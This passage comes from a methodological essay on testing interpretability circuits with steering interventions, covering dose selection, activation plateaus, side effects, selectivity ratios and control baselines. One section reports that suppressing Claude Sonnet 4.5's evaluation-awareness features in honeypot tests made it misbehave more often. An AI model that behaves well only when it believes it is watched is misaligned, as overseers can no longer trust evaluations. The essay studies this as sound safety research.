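If this explanation is right, the effect at a factor of −5 should be three times the effect at −1, as long as nothing has shut off, because a factor of −1 changes a feature by twice its normal value and a factor of −5 changes it by six times. If the effect is much more than three times as large, the incomplete capture of one signal doesn't fully explain the result. Comparing the two logit changes is enough to check this, without a new experiment.

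A stronger dose also can't fully substitute for the features the dictionary missed. It removes extra signal along the directions the dictionary did find, which gives the right result only if later layers respond to the total signal and not to its parts.

Ameisen and colleagues add that supernodes need different intervention strengths because their outgoing edges differ in number and strength. Since the graph contains those edges, researchers could use them to calculate the intervention strength each supernode needs before running the experiment. Comparing these predictions with the results would be another test of the graph.

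### When the result determines the dose

Trying many strengths is useful, but reporting only the one that worked best makes the test much weaker. Suppose a result that looks like a success has a 5% chance of occurring at any given strength even if the graph is wrong. If researchers try 60 strengths and the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

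Neighbouring strengths usually give similar results, so the real figure is lower. If the strengths tested amount to ten independent attempts, it is 40%. The problem is smaller for a very specific result, such as "Sacramento", than for one like "the logit fell".

Choosing the intervention strength with the largest measured effect also exaggerates the size of the effect, because that measurement is the largest partly by chance.

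Researchers can either choose the strength on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another, keeping the layer range fixed, or set the strength beforehand. Zero is an obvious choice for an active feature. For an inactive feature, they can use its value from a matching prompt, such as the value of a California feature on a sentence about Oakland.

An effect that holds on held-out prompts shows that the dose works reliably, but it can show how the network normally works only if the dose is also realistic. A large dose of a feature near the output can promote that feature's token on new prompts as easily as on old ones.

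### Small changes that have almost no effect

Language models often barely respond to a small change in their activations, then respond sharply once the change is large enough. The flat part of the dose-response curve is called an activation plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel described plateaus in GPT-2 in 2024, and more recent work has measured them in larger models.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotate the residual stream at an early layer toward a chosen direction without changing its length, then measure how far the stream has moved near the end of the network. The edge of the plateau is the angle at which this response passes a threshold.

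They suggest that plateaus may be a form of error correction. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, each active feature causes slight false readings of others, and the network has to ignore these while still responding to real signals. It should then be more sensitive to single feature directions than to mixtures of them. To measure this, they fit an exponent $p$ to the plateau's edge. When $p = 2$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as either one alone. In general, the mixture has to be longer by a factor of

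$$2^{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{p}}$$

In Gemma-2-9B, the average $p$ was 2.42 for directions built from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender. It was 2.28 for SAE features and 2.03 for random directions. The result for concept directions also held in five other models.

The preference is small. At $p = 2.4$, an even mixture needs to be only about 6% longer than a pure direction. Even a direction that mixes a feature equally with noise the network ignores would need to be only 41% longer. Badly aligned decoder directions alone therefore probably don't explain why some interventions need factors like −5 or 15.

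Plateaus matter most when researchers inject a feature. The perturbed texts were short pieces of ordinary web text, mostly unrelated to the chosen direction, so perturbing them was much like switching on an inactive feature. We would therefore expect an injection's dose-response curve to start late even if the graph is right. There is less reason to expect a late start when ablating an active feature, because the network may already be using its signal.

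Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge other explanations for plateaus. The network may have learned general robustness, or it may pull unusual activations back toward typical ones without treating individual features specially. Whichever explanation is correct, a circuit test needs doses on both sides of the plateau's edge.

### How large is a large change?

The steering factor is a poor measure of how unusual an intervention is. If a feature's activation never exceeds 10 on natural text, a factor of 5 keeps an activation of 1 within the natural range, while a factor of 2 raises an activation of 8 to 16, which is outside it.

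Comparing the length of the change with distances between real activations is more informative. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) perturbed layer 6 activations by lengths from 0 to 101. Two real activations in that layer were 81.59 apart on average, so the strongest perturbations moved the activation farther than replacing it with one from an unrelated text typically would.

Length isn't enough either, because the effect depends so much on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most responsive directions could affect the output about 70 times as much as the least responsive ones. This may help explain why, as Wes Gurnee reported in 2024, SAE reconstruction errors disturb a model's output more than random errors of the same size. Random errors probably fall mostly in directions the model hardly uses, so equal length doesn't make the two comparable.

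Features can also have realistic values individually but not in combination. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features, copying some of the statistical and geometric properties of real ones. These affected GPT-2 more like real activations than simpler mixtures of features did, but they still lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. Researchers who change a whole supernode should therefore check whether its features ever have those values together.

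### Strong doses and silent pathways

Grant and colleagues give a small example in which an intervention produces the right answer through a unit that no natural input activates. Their network has four inputs and three hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)$$
$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5), \qquad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The network outputs "class A" if the three units add up to more than zero. Class A contains the inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). $h_3$ is zero for all four inputs.

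The difference between the two class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B input changes the answer to A, but only because $h_3$ rises to 0.5; the other two units stay at zero. Adding it to the second class B input also changes the answer, but through $h_1$, which real class A inputs do use.

Grant and colleagues add the difference once. Scaling it shows what happens to the second input, where the intervention had worked for a good reason:

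| Multiple of the difference added | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Share of the score from the silent unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.5 | 59% |

At a dose of 3, more than half of the effect comes from $h_3$, a unit that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour. Choosing the dose by its score would still favour 3 over 1, because stronger doses score higher. The much faster rise in the score once $h_3$ becomes active is a warning sign in the dose-response curve.

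Moving activations outside their normal range isn't always harmful, because the unusual part of the change may lie in directions that don't affect later layers or the output. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim, since an artificial activation may be fine for showing that a direction can control the output but useless for showing how the network normally produces it. They recommend reporting any departure from natural activations that could affect later layers, and repeating the intervention in other contexts, where a pathway that seemed harmless may change the output.

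However, keeping an intervention close to natural activations doesn't guarantee that it works through the right mechanism. Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers knew exactly which interventions depended on them. They then ran 1.4 million interventions of several kinds and strengths, including average differences scaled by factors of up to 5.

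They tested whether distance from natural activations could identify the successes that relied on a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, their measures of distance to neighbouring activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The misleading successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A small distance is therefore poor evidence of a realistic mechanism, although the comparison pools very different interventions and so doesn't show that lowering the dose of one particular feature is useless.

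Liu and Chen use a better check, which restricts each MLP neuron in the later layers to the range of values it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. If most of it disappears, the intervention relied on activity that doesn't normally accompany that answer. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. It did much worse, at 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

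In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. This is encouraging, but the check could have missed unusual combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a subject-verb agreement task did rely on such neurons, but Liu and Chen had deliberately kept that search away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. None of the interventions used transcoder features, so running the same check after steering a supernode would show whether the strong doses common in circuit work have this problem.

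### What to report

Researchers should report the feature's activation on the prompt, its range on ordinary text, and the doses they used, all in the same units. For an active feature, sensible doses would include multiplying its activation by 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and also by 2 if the result is still within the natural range. Doses above the normal activation are important because strengthening a feature that drives the output should raise the output, just as weakening the feature should lower it, unless something downstream is already saturated. Researchers can also include negative factors, but the plot should mark these as giving activations the feature never has naturally.

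The observed slope should appear next to the predicted one. In the toy chain, the prediction is 0.3 logits per unit. Suppose the average slope over 20 prompts is 0.2, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.26. The feature then contributes to the output, but less than the graph predicts. If the interval instead runs from 0.05 to 0.35, the data are consistent with both the predicted slope and one a third as large, so the test confirms little beyond the direction of the effect.

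Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts, because six doses on one prompt share the same text and graph and so aren't six independent observations. Each prompt's graph also gives its own predicted slope. Plotting observed slopes against predicted ones shows whether the graphs' predictions separate strong effects from weak ones, and it avoids dividing by predictions close to zero.

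Tests within the normal range have smaller effects but can still be informative. *poking and editing the circuits* compares two small subcircuits that matched a full model equally well on noisy and unfamiliar inputs. It sets shared nodes to values from their normal operating range and compares the resulting output changes with those in the full model. One subcircuit tracks the full model more closely, a difference the earlier tests had not revealed.

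## What else does the intervention change?

An attribution graph predicts which features and outputs an intervention will change and which will stay the same. Changes it doesn't predict are off-target effects. For example, when Claude adds 36 and 59, suppressing the last-digit features should not change the model's estimate of the sum's size, and it mostly doesn't. If the intervention had disrupted both the last-digit path and the size path, the wrong answer would not have been evidence that the paths are separate.

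An edge can be missing from a pruned graph even when the local replacement model predicts a change. Researchers can get the full list of predictions by running the same intervention in the unpruned local replacement model.

### Three kinds of off-target effect

An intervention can affect other branches of the same graph, other outputs for the same prompt, or the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. Researchers check the other branches by recording the activation of every untargeted supernode as a fraction of its normal value.

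For other outputs, they can use the KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after the intervention. This includes the intended change to the target token X, but we can separate the two parts exactly. If X's probability goes from $p$ to $q$,

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} + (1-p)\,\text{KL}(P_{rest} \,\|\, Q_{rest})$$

where $P_{rest}$ and $Q_{rest}$ are the probabilities of all the other tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. The last term is zero if the intervention changes only X's logit. Suppose (with invented numbers) that X, Y and Z start at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If they end at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.18 and the last term is zero, since Y is still twice as likely as Z. If they end at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, X has fallen by the same amount, but the last term adds 0.07. When the graph predicts changes to several tokens, the comparison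 should be with the predicted probabilities instead.

A single overall score can miss an intervention's unintended effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports experiments on social bias in which steering pretrained models suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. Steering fine-tuned models mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, but aggregate scores hid this difference.

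Researchers usually measure an intervention's effect on unrelated prompts by benchmark accuracy and perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's next-token predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. Ablating a feature or multiplying its activation changes nothing on text where the feature is inactive, so these measures are most informative for interventions that add a fixed amount of a feature or clamp it to a high value.

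General benchmarks can also miss damage to behaviour close to the target. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), distinguish general specificity (preserving fluency and unrelated abilities), control specificity (preserving related behaviours) and robustness specificity (preserving those related behaviours on unfamiliar inputs). When they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, the models could keep their general abilities and ordinary refusals while becoming less resistant to adversarial prompts.

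### A selectivity ratio

One way to summarize the effects inside a graph is to divide the average change in the supernodes that should change by the average change in those that shouldn't:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{mean } |\text{change}| \text{ where the graph predicts a change}}{\text{mean } |\text{change}| \text{ where the graph predicts none}}$$

All the numbers in this example are invented.

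| Supernode | Graph's prediction | Change at factor 0 | Change at factor −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Falls | −36% | −70% |
| Q | Falls | −30% | −62% |
| R | No change | −5% | −20% |
| S | No change | +8% | +35% |
| T | No change | −2% | −11% |
| **Selectivity** | | 33 / 5 = 6.6 | 66 / 22 = 3.0 |

The stronger intervention has twice the intended effect but is less than half as selective. The absolute values matter because the signed changes in R, S and T at −3 average only +1%. Researchers should report both averages along with the ratio, which becomes very large when the denominator is close to zero. They should also choose the supernodes before running the intervention, since leaving out S would raise the ratio at −3 from 3.0 to 4.3.

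*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses the inverse of a similar ratio. Duan added one unit of a feature's decoder direction, counted the later SAE features that moved by more than 0.05, and divided that count by the size of the change in the logits. The count includes features that the steered feature is supposed to influence, so it measures how widely an effect spreads. A circuit test would count only features that move when the graph predicts they won't, or that move by a different amount than it predicts.

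Duan also tested whether each feature had the same effect on the output in different contexts. In GPT-2 Small, the cosine similarity between a feature's effect in one context and its average effect was around 0.6 (ignoring sign), while in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B it was only about 0.2. The feature was normally inactive in many of these contexts, which may lower these figures. Still, a good selectivity ratio on one prompt is weak evidence that the feature is selective on others.

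### Off-target effects that freezing attention hides

Freezing attention patterns can make an intervention look more selective than it is. Suppose an attention head gives 90% of its attention to a token that would add 2 to Y's logit at full attention, and the rest to a token that adds nothing. The head then adds 1.8 to Y's logit. Ablating feature A reduces the 90% to 50%, which should lower Y's logit by 0.8. But if the patterns are frozen, the head still adds 1.8, and Y seems unaffected.

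Clamping MLP outputs has a similar effect, since an untargeted supernode inside the patched range can change only through direct edges. We can therefore learn little about the original model from seeing that the supernode hardly moved.

The remedy is to run each intervention twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free, and keep everything else the same. The difference between the runs measures what the intervention does by redirecting attention. If the selectivity ratio falls from 6.6 to 2 when attention is free, the graph may still be right about the paths it shows, but ablating the feature affects more of the model than the one path it was meant to remove.

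Benchmark tests usually let attention change, because there are no saved attention patterns for the new tokens once the model generates a different answer. An intervention can therefore give a clean result with frozen attention and still lead to a low benchmark score.

### Measured side effects

Most of the evidence comes from attempts to control models by adding a feature throughout the text, which is a larger intervention than changing it at one token. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and politics by adding a constant to the activations, scaled by a factor from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed fairly close to normal for all 29 features when the factor was between −5 and 5, and fell sharply outside that range.

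Even within that range, some features affected answers that had little to do with their labels. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. So an intervention can leave general abilities intact and still affect unrelated answers. But the researchers sampled only ten answers per question, so small differences are unreliable.

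In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found much larger harmful side effects when they clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to a high value.

| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of unsafe prompts | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refusals of safe prompts | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
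| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The prompts in the first two rows come from the WildGuard test set. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the benchmark questions, so refusals don't explain the lower benchmark scores. Poor SAE reconstruction doesn't explain them either, since they added the reconstruction error back. Steering a feature for philosophy could do even more damage, which suggests the problem isn't specific to refusal. They saw the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B.

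Newer work measures a wider range of effects. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) steered MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They chose features with reliable labels and used a language model to judge the changes in 7,906 reports. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports had the intended change and no others. For some features, more than half the reports had unintended changes and almost none had the intended one. For example, steering a feature for notifying someone by telephone made the model report a collapsed lung. Because the judge compared whole generated reports, these figures probably exaggerate the side effects inside the network.

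Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurements in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They tested 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered along differences between average activations on contrasting prompts, not along dictionary features. For each direction, they chose a range of strengths that kept the text coherent, generated answers at five strengths, and had another model score every behaviour from 1 to 4.

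Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. The text stayed coherent, and random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so general damage can't explain most of these effects. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. Many apparently separate side effects may therefore be one effect measured by several scores.

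Side effects aren't always large. *CircuitSteer* (2026) steers circuits of SAE features across several layers. On a toxicity test, the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity stayed close to 1 at every strength in Gemma and Llama models, while it exceeded 1.5 for two other methods at moderate strengths. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, so the paper treats ratios near zero as a sign of collapse too.

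Tests of attribution graphs can report both the intended effect and general damage. For a prompt seeking unsafe advice about pills, *ADAG* (2026) gives the rates of unsafe and incoherent answers after steering each supernode. Ablating "pills safety redirect" raised the rate of unsafe answers from 28% to 88%, but incoherent answers also rose from 5% to 21%. The two final rates total more than 100%, so some incoherent answers must have been counted as unsafe. By contrast, ablating "urgent medication reminders" produced no unsafe or incoherent answers in 50 samples.

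### What an off-target effect implies

A feature may have several roles. The "_6 + _9" feature contributes to solving addition problems and to predicting the year of a citation, so suppressing it should affect both. The effect on citations is evidence against a label like "addition problems" but not against the feature's edges in an addition graph. To check for a second role, researchers can draw a graph for the prompt where the unexpected effect appeared. If the feature is normally active on that prompt and the graph predicts the effect, the feature probably has two roles.

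The intervention can also cause interference if the feature's decoder direction overlaps with the encoder directions of features outside the hypothesis. Each overlap may be tiny, but there are many. With 100,000 random unit directions in 2,500 dimensions, adding a vector of length 50 changes the projection onto a typical direction by about 1, and onto about six of them by at least 4. Most small changes don't push a feature past its threshold, so these effects tend to appear suddenly as the dose increases. If they appear, neighbouring features may also be producing part of the intended effect.

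Overlap explains only some of the side effects. In GPT-2 Small, Duan found that features with more crowded decoder directions tended to disturb more of the later features, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was how strongly the feature directly changed the logits. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in their effects on each other. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity can't predict these opposite signs, because it is the same whichever of the two is steered. Interference can differ depending on which feature is steered, because it depends on that feature's decoder and the other feature's encoder.

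General damage is the least informative explanation of an intervention's effect, because it could produce the expected effect even if the graph were wrong. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reversed random sets of features that matched the chosen ones in number and layer. The original answer disappeared in 74% to 88% of cases in most domains, but the random sets almost never produced the intended new answer. Losing the original answer is therefore weak evidence for a circuit unless other outputs stay intact.

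Interventions of similar size can do very different amounts of damage. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares sets of three unrelated features, steered with nearly equal total length. None produced the target behaviour in 360 samples, but the share of degenerate text ranged from 8% to 54% among the four sets with individually reported results. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) suppresses directions associated with fabricating information. At a strength of −1.5, perplexity on Wikipedia text reached about 14 for a direction taken from the end of the prompt and 276 for one taken from the response. The response directions also steered the model less effectively.

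### Training a replacement to have fewer side effects

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, reduced side effects by retraining the part of the model they steer. They replaced one MLP with a transcoder and trained the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector so that steering would increase the target behaviour but leave responses to harmful requests unchanged, and outputs without steering would match the original model's. They then froze the transcoder, discarded the temporary vector and used existing methods to find new steering directions.

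The target behaviour was a preference for answers that accept correction. As a measure of side effects, the researchers used the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests, on three datasets they hadn't used in training. These are the results for steering vectors trained only on the target behaviour:

| Measure and model | Original, no steering | Original, steered | Replacement, no steering | Replacement, steered |
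|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, Gemma-3-4B | 11.4% | 42.5% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Harmful compliance, Gemma-3-12B | 10.9% | 35.0% | 11.1% | 12.9% |
| Harmful compliance, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2% | 20.4% | 16.3% | 15.4% |
| Target preference, Gemma-3-4B | 77.1% | 79.7% | 78.5% | 79.6% |
| Target preference, Gemma-3-12B | 73.2% | 82.0% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| Target preference, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 74.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% |

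The method clearly reduces this side effect, but the replacement differs from the original even without steering. In Gemma-3-12B, the target preference rises by 11 percentage points, and 5 of those come from installing the replacement.

The clean results also aren't evidence that the original model keeps the two behaviours separate. Yu and colleagues ran the steered model with the transcoder in place of the original MLP and without adding back the reconstruction error. They also trained the transcoder to keep steering from affecting harmful requests. A graph drawn from such a transcoder might show two separate branches where the original model has one shared mechanism.

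The retrained transcoder could still suggest an intervention to test in the original model. Researchers could record how steering changes the transcoder's output and add the same change to the original MLP's output. The later layers are identical in both models. If harmful compliance stays low, the original model responds selectively to a direction that the usual methods missed. If compliance rises, the protection depends on some other part of the retrained transcoder's output, one that may have little effect until someone steers the model.

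## Which baselines separate a confirmed mechanism from a direction that merely works?

A direction merely works if steering along it produces the expected answer whether or not the original model uses it on the prompt. Two baselines are especially good at detecting such directions. One steers a feature that promotes the same answer but is not in the graph, and the other steers the tested feature on prompts where it has no role in the graph. Easier baselines, such as steering along a random direction, rule out only cruder explanations.

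Several of these baselines are matched controls, which are interventions of the same size, at the same layer and token, along a direction that is not part of the hypothesis. The table lists the baselines roughly from least to most strict.

| Baseline | Rival explanation it removes | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any change of this size has the effect | A direction the network happens to be sensitive to |
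| Random active feature, matched for layer, activation and decoder length | Removing anything the network wrote here has the effect | A feature that pushes the answer directly |
| Feature with the same top output tokens but no place in the graph | Any direction that promotes this token has the effect | A concept direction that simpler methods find too |
| Difference-of-means direction, or a prompt | The dictionary adds nothing to simpler methods | A useful feature that the network doesn't use on this prompt |
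| Same feature on prompts where the graph gives it no role | The feature has this effect everywhere | A graph that is right about when the feature matters but wrong about the route |
| Features from an untrained or partly frozen dictionary | Any large dictionary contains features that pass | A circuit shaped by the design of the trained dictionary |
| Second kind of replacement model | The circuit comes from one dictionary's design | Errors that both designs share |

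### Random directions and random features

A random direction is an easy baseline to beat because it points mostly into dimensions that later layers hardly respond to. Ong and colleagues found that random directions hardly changed the behaviour scores. A harder baseline draws random directions with the same covariance as real activations, so that they favour the dimensions in which activations vary most. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used this as one way to generate random feature directions.

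A random feature that is active on the prompt is a stricter control. To match it for size, researchers can choose one whose activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vector equals the same product for the tested feature. Ablating a feature with an activation of 4 and a decoder length of 1.5 removes a vector of length 6, so a suitable control might have an activation of 12 and a decoder length of 0.5. For a CLT feature, the removed vectors should match in length at every layer the feature writes to.

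Matching the controls to the tested feature's layer matters because features in some layers are much harder to steer with. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of features in layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model failed to respond within the tested range of steering strengths, compared with 46% in layer 36. A layer 20 feature could easily outperform controls from layer 36 without having any special role.

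Active controls matter more for ablations than for swaps, because the random features in the probe-prompting experiments often removed the original answer but almost never produced the intended new one. Some controls also contribute to the answer, and the graph includes a predicted influence for each control. A control with a large effect therefore counts against the graph only if its predicted influence was small.

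Controls are clearly needed when a disrupted model might also show the measured behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments in which researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness (its recognition that a scenario is a test). They measured the effects in honeypot scenarios (staged opportunities to misbehave) and in longer audits. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more often.

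*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the researchers steered with both SAE features and directions from contrasting prompts, such as statements that a scenario is real or fictional. Using both makes it less likely that a flaw in the SAE dictionary caused the effect. But one of the evaluation-related features was for "AI safety". Suppressing it could worsen the model's behaviour by weakening its representation of safety, even if recognising tests had no influence on its behaviour.

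Comparison with control features shows how much of the increase is specific to evaluation awareness. In a hypothetical example, suppressing the awareness features raises the rate of misaligned behaviour from 2% to 12%. If steering unrelated features equally hard raises the rate to 3%, nearly all of the increase is specific to the awareness features. If it raises the rate to 10%, most of the increase comes from steering at that strength. A stricter control would be to steer a safety feature that doesn't respond to signs of a test.

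### Features that promote the same tokens

Suppose replacing the Texas feature with the California feature changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", but so does injecting a control feature that promotes "Sacramento" and is missing from the California graph. The changed answer is then weak evidence for the path through the state. Asking for the state's largest city instead should distinguish the two features, because the California feature should lead to "Los Angeles" while the control should still push toward "Sacramento".

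To find controls like this, researchers need to know how strongly each feature promotes its own tokens. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure this with an output score. They take the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most promotes, run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and add ten times the activation of the most active feature. For the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $V$, they calculate

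$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with the intervention minus $P$ without it. A layer 22 feature for "hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it made the model continue "She saw" with a description of a girl whose hair was a mess. A layer 8 feature that responds to the word "primary" scored almost zero. Strong steering with it only made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

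A good control would have about the same output score as the tested feature without being a near-copy of it. Dictionaries often split one feature into several, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that features close to the direction of a trained concept classifier tend to steer about equally well. If a control's decoder direction closely matches the tested feature's, the control's success may only show that the graph is missing part of a supernode.

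### What steering benchmarks measure

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that steering with SAE features worked less well than much simpler methods. They tried to make two Gemma-2 models include a given concept in their answers, using 500 concepts at each of four layers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is low if any one of them is low.

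Across the four layers, the average steering score was 0.894 for prompting and 0.165 for SAE features. A difference-of-means direction, which is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it, scored 0.239. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is guessing, but the steering score was only 0.157. A feature that detects a concept well can therefore still be poor at producing it.

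Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. They reran the SAE test on Gemma-2-9B and removed features with low output scores. In the table below, LoRA is a form of finetuning that trains only a small number of parameters, and ReFT-r1 is a direction trained to both detect and produce the concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
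| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Measured from the rerun, the selection closes most of the gap to LoRA at layer 20 but less than half of it at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the figures in *AxBench*. Relative to their own rerun, it is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. About three quarters of the total gain at layer 31 came from the rerun alone, a change they attribute to different instructions or an unstable judge. Researchers should therefore run their controls alongside the tested feature rather than take them from another paper.

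The filter also removes concepts whose features fail it, while the other methods are scored on all concepts. If the remaining concepts are easier to produce, the comparison favours SAEs. In a separate experiment with a useful control, Arad and colleagues found that random feature subsets of the same size gave no significant improvement.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also obtained scores close to LoRA's, mainly by labelling features better. They matched features to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a strength for each feature. Adding the output score helped only modestly. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so part of the improvement may come from simpler concepts. *AxBench* had acknowledged that poor labels partly caused the low SAE scores.

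None of these scores can confirm or refute a circuit. They measure whether a feature can bring a concept into a whole answer, often at high strength, while a graph describes what the feature does at its normal strength on one prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage", and prompting will probably remain the better way to control a model. Prompting's advantage doesn't count against a circuit, because a prompt changes the entire computation.

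A feature with a low steering score may still have an important role in a circuit. Arad and colleagues found that middle-layer features tend to have low output scores, and suggest that these features may play intermediate roles. For example, a two-step account requires a "Texas" feature that helps later layers produce "Austin", but a filter that keeps only features that promote their own tokens could remove it.

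A difference-of-means direction is a more relevant baseline for circuits than a prompt. Suppose adding the average activation difference between Texas and California prompts swaps the capitals at its natural strength, but the dictionary's features need ten times their normal strength to do the same. Then the later layers probably respond to something those features only partly capture.

### The same feature on other prompts

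A feature that matters only in a particular circuit should have little effect on prompts where the graph gives it no role. Ablation controls need prompts where the feature is active, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing and the control would pass automatically. For injections, researchers can add the same amount of the feature to an unrelated prompt. If the California features also produce "Sacramento" after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they are probably increasing the word's probability directly.

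Arad and colleagues' output score shows why this control is useful. They calculate it on a neutral prompt that gives the model no reason to produce the feature's tokens, so a high score means that the feature has its effect without any relevant circuit. Selecting features by output score therefore favors those for which a changed answer is the weakest evidence of a circuit. However, the score uses a very large dose, and a feature that fails the control at that dose might still be specific at its normal activation.

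The best example of this kind of control is still the rhyming-poem experiment, in which Lindsey and colleagues injected the same "green" feature at different tokens.

### Dictionaries with random parts

If a dictionary with random features can produce the same results, passing the test is weak evidence about what training found. Korznikov and colleagues built such dictionaries by restricting how SAEs could learn. One version froze every decoder direction at its random starting value. Another let the directions move but required them to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A third froze the encoder instead.

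The dictionaries whose decoders could change a little scored close to fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and 0.69 on classifying concepts with a single feature, compared with 0.72. On causal editing, which tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others, they scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs scored 0.72.

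However, a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning. A vector can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions. If all the feature directions were random, the best match for any direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09. Calling these dictionaries "near random" therefore makes them sound less trained than they are.

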